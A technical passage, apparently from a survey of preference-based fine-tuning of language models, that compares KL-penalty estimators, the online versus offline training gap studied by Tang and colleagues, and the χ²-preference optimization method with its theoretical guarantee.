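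The experiments compare two of the estimates that Tang and Munos analysed, the plain log ratio and the low-variance estimate. Either one can be subtracted from the reward, where it only weights the gradient of the log probability, or added to the loss and differentiated directly.

The gradients in this table are for the earlier two-response example, where π_ref is uniform and the policy gives the first response probability 0.75. A positive gradient pulls the policy back towards π_ref, and the correct gradient is 0.206. The last column shows what Shah and colleagues observed in language models.

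| Estimate | Place | Average gradient | On-policy training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log ratio | Reward | 0.206 | stable |
| Log ratio | Loss | 0 | unstable |
| Low-variance | Reward | −0.044 | collapse |
| Low-variance | Loss | 0.250 | stable |

The negative entry suggests a reason for the collapse. With the low-variance estimate in the reward, the average gradient is

∇KL(π_θ, π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref, π_θ).

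Near the reference, the two gradients nearly cancel, so the penalty has almost no effect. In the two-response example, the difference is always negative away from the reference, so the "penalty" pushes the policy further from it. Shah and colleagues suggest high bias and variance as the cause.

Their main on-policy runs trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH problems with coefficients from 0.05 to 1. The low-variance estimate in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every coefficient. Noise from the log ratio in the loss destabilized Qwen at some coefficients and Llama at all but one.

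Of the two stable arrangements, putting the log ratio in the reward gave better models. At a coefficient of 0.05, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the advantages were 16% and 4%. All arrangements used fresh samples, so fresher data doesn't explain the difference. The mechanism is less certain. The researchers tracked entropy and KL(π_ref, π_θ), but neither explained the gap.

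However, smaller KL coefficients gave higher scores on MATH, and training without any KL penalty did best in an on-policy code-reasoning experiment with Qwen3-4B. When a program checks the answers, there is no learned reward model to exploit, so one of the usual reasons for a KL penalty is weaker.

The results were different with off-policy data. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, using responses from older versions of the policy at three levels of delay and a penalty coefficient of 0.005. Training was unstable without a penalty but stable with either the log ratio in the reward or the low-variance estimate in the loss. Both arrangements were also stable when Qwen2.5-7B trained on MATH with delayed responses. None of the four arrangements has an unbiased KL gradient on such data, so a penalty can be useful even when its gradient is biased.

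They did not test the squared estimate ½a(y)², which most closely resembles the penalty in an offline preference loss. But their results are a reason to avoid the obvious shortcut of adding the average log ratio of the dataset's responses to the DPO loss and differentiating it. Minimizing that term lowers the probability of those responses, which is a poor way to keep the model near its reference.

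### Fresh pairs at equal KL

On-policy preference data changes both the linear term of the loss and the penalty. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo et al., 2024) measured the combined effect.

The experiment used T5 models on four datasets: summarization, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and conversations from Chat Arena. As in the GPO experiment, an 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled every pair. The same model was later used to compare each policy with a policy trained online against it. The offline method trained a 770-million-parameter policy on the relabelled pairs with IPO. The online method first trained a second, 770-million-parameter preference model on the same labels, then used it to label new pairs from the policy at each step. Both methods therefore started from the same preference information.

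The loss was also identical. The paper's main equation sets the target margin to β/2, but its appendix implies 1/(2β), which agrees with the statement that a larger β regularizes more. At the default β = 0.1, the appendix's target is 5.

Tang and colleagues measured win rates on 2,048 prompts and plotted them against KL. They pooled offline runs with three learning rates, three values of β and two training lengths. At the same KL, the online policies generally won more often than the offline ones, and their best win rates were higher on all four datasets. The differences were largest for summarization and helpfulness.

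If one policy outperforms another at the same KL from π_ref, a smaller KL can't be the reason. A better penalty could still contribute, because two policies at the same KL may differ from π_ref in different ways. Part of an offline policy's KL can come from changes in the probability of responses that no rater has judged, whereas a penalty on the policy's own responses discourages such changes.

Tang and colleagues tested five other explanations:

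| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online data covers more responses | Save the online run's pairs, shuffle them, and train offline | Little improvement, except on Chat Arena |
| The dataset's responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs from the finished online policy | Win rates stay low |
| Offline policies classify pairs less accurately | Compare accuracy with win rate | Little correlation |
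| Contrasting two responses causes the problem | Fine-tune on the preferred response only | The gap persists on two of three datasets |
| The policies are too small | Use 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrows slowly |

The shuffling test is the most informative. Training on the saved pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences. Shuffling keeps every prompt, response and label, but the policy no longer trains on pairs it has just generated. This removed most of the online advantage. Light shuffling did no harm, so the pairs need only be approximately on-policy.

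This means that broader coverage and extra labels alone can't explain the results for the 770-million-parameter IPO policies on most of the datasets. It doesn't isolate the effect of the KL penalty, because shuffling also changes the linear term. To separate the two effects, one could train on the dataset's labelled pairs and add the squared penalty on fresh unlabelled pairs, which is close to what HyPO does. Song and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO's win rates on TL;DR are still below published results for PPO, so fixing the penalty alone may not be enough.

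Fine-tuning on preferred responses uses a loss with no reference policy and no quadratic term, yet online training still did better than offline training on two datasets. A gap can therefore arise without a mismatched penalty. But with this loss, shuffled online data worked about as well as ordered data over the range of KL that training reached. Order mattered mainly with IPO, whose two terms both have a simple interpretation only when the pairs are on-policy.

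Coverage also explained more in larger models. On two of the three datasets tested, going from 770 million to 11 billion parameters closed much of the gap between shuffled and online training, so the case against coverage is strongest for the smallest policies. Surprisingly, online policies wrote better responses than offline policies even though they ranked at most 50% of the dataset's pairs correctly, compared with 60% to 70% for offline policies.

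Existing theory guarantees the optimal IPO policy a minimum win rate against μ, the policy that generated the data, but that minimum can be below ½. The optimal policy maximizes its win rate against μ minus β·KL(π_θ, π_ref). Copying μ would score ½ − β·KL(μ, π_ref), so the optimal policy's win rate against μ must be at least that. With β = 0.1, this lower bound falls to zero once KL(μ, π_ref) reaches 5. Tang and colleagues read the theory as predicting an improvement over μ, so they consider the test with high-quality responses a failure of the theory. Their explanation, that μ covers too few responses in practice, may also be right.

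Offline training did better when at least one response in each pair came from π_ref. Pairs from two later online policies gave worse results, even though the responses in each pair differed more in quality. This fits the local calculation, in which the squared penalty is about twice the KL divergence when μ = π_ref. It would also fit if the linear term gives better directions on responses the policy is likely to produce. Under either explanation, sampling pairs from the starting model helps a developer who can't train online.

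### Changing the margin instead of the loss

χ²-preference optimization (χPO) keeps the data fixed and takes no fresh samples. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL itself is too weak a penalty for offline training, because it lets a policy put a lot of probability on rare responses at modest cost.

Write w(y) = π_θ(y)/π_ref(y) for the probability ratio, so that a(y) = log w(y). The χ² divergence is

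χ²(π_θ, π_ref) = ½E₀[(w − 1)²] = ½(E[w] − 1),

where E₀ averages over π_ref and E over the policy. KL averages the logarithm of w instead of w itself. If a policy puts nearly all its probability on a response that π_ref produces once in 10,000 samples, KL is 9.2 and χ² is about 5,000.

Huang and colleagues choose χ² because it measures how well a reward model's accuracy carries over from π_ref to another policy. If the mean squared reward error under π_ref is ε, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average absolute error under π_θ to

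√((1 + 2χ²)·ε).

Penalizing χ² therefore limits how far the policy moves from the reference where its rewards are least reliable. A small KL doesn't guarantee this, because some probability ratios can still be very large.

DPO's derivation doesn't carry over directly. The best policy under a χ² penalty may give some responses exactly zero probability, and then the reward no longer follows from the probability ratio. Huang and colleagues add a KL penalty to prevent this and obtain the link function

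φ(w) = w + log w.

In the loss, βρ becomes β[φ(w(y_w)) − φ(w(y_l))], clipped to a fixed range. In DPO, the link function φ is log w. The scalar loss f is still logistic, so its slope, curvature and κ are unchanged.

The χPO margin is ρ + w(y_w) − w(y_l). Near the reference, w ≈ 1 + a, so the margin is about 2ρ and χPO behaves like DPO with twice the β. Farther from the reference, χPO limits the ratio w much more than doubling β does. Suppose β = 0.1 and a response has a reward 1 higher than a typical response with w = 1. Under KL, its ratio is e^10, or about 22,026. Doubling β reduces that to 148, and χPO reduces it to 8.8.

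Changing f can't have this effect. It alters the reward differences that the data imply, or how far training goes, but any loss of the form f(βρ) stays the same when both responses' log probabilities shift by the same amount. χPO's margin changes under such a shift. In the earlier example of a single pair, a policy that gives the two responses probabilities of 0.03 and 0.02 has the same DPO margin as one that gives them 0.015 and 0.01, but their unscaled χPO margins are 2.10 and 1.60. For the same preference, χPO therefore gives a lower loss to the policy that keeps more probability on the pair.

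But the gap in coverage remains. If both responses start equally likely and lose the same amount of probability, their ratios stay equal and the χPO margin stays zero, regardless of which responses gain the lost probability.

### What χPO's guarantee requires

For n preference pairs sampled from π_ref, Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, χPO's average reward falls short of a comparison policy's by at most a quantity proportional to

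√(C*/n), where C* is the average of π*(y)/π_ref(y) under the comparison policy π*.

Only π* needs good coverage. Song and colleagues' guarantee for DPO requires it for every policy under consideration. But the theorem for χPO makes other assumptions:

- Raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, and true rewards are bounded.
- The policy class contains the optimal policy for the combined χ² and KL penalty.
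- Implicit reward differences are bounded for all responses, including those outside the data.

The last assumption excludes very large probability ratios. Huang and colleagues argue that this doesn't make the problem trivial, because any class of bounded reward models produces suitable χPO policies, whereas the corresponding DPO policies can have exponentially large ratios. But their clipping acts only on pairs in the dataset, so it can't enforce the bound elsewhere. The best β also depends on C*, which a developer doesn't know.

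They illustrate the advantage with four responses. A safe response has reference probability ½ and reward ½. Two rare responses have probability 1/(2n) each, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. The fourth has the remaining probability and reward 0. With n = 100 pairs, there is a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. A reward model may then swap their rewards.

This table shows the policies that follow from that mistake, calculated from the closed-form solutions:

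| Policy | Safe response | Bad rare response | True average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.005 | 0.255 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.402 | 0.596 | 0.201 |
| DPO, β = 0.2 | 0.831 | 0.101 | 0.416 |
| χPO, β = 0.1 | 0.934 | 0.029 | 0.467 |

At β = 0.1, DPO ends up worse than the reference policy. But χPO with β = 0.1 is locally equivalent to DPO with β = 0.2, and most of the difference between the two methods disappears when they are compared at those values. The rest comes from the link function, which Huang and colleagues prove matters more as n grows, since no choice of β then gives DPO an error rate comparable to χPO's.

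They also analyse a simpler remedy that needs no fresh samples, which is to add a supervised fine-tuning loss on responses from π_ref to the DPO loss. The added term equals KL(π_ref, π_θ) up to a constant. They show that this remedy fails on a similar example, and that existing guarantees for it require a convex policy class, which language models don't form. Because the term averages over responses that π_ref commonly produces, it penalizes moving probability away from those responses but hardly depends on which rare response receives it.

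Huang and colleagues compare χPO with DPO on TL;DR summarization. Both methods learn from a fixed set of preference pairs, so newly collected data can't explain a difference between them. A fair test of the link function should also compare χPO with DPO at twice χPO's β, because stronger regularization near the reference could otherwise explain any gain.
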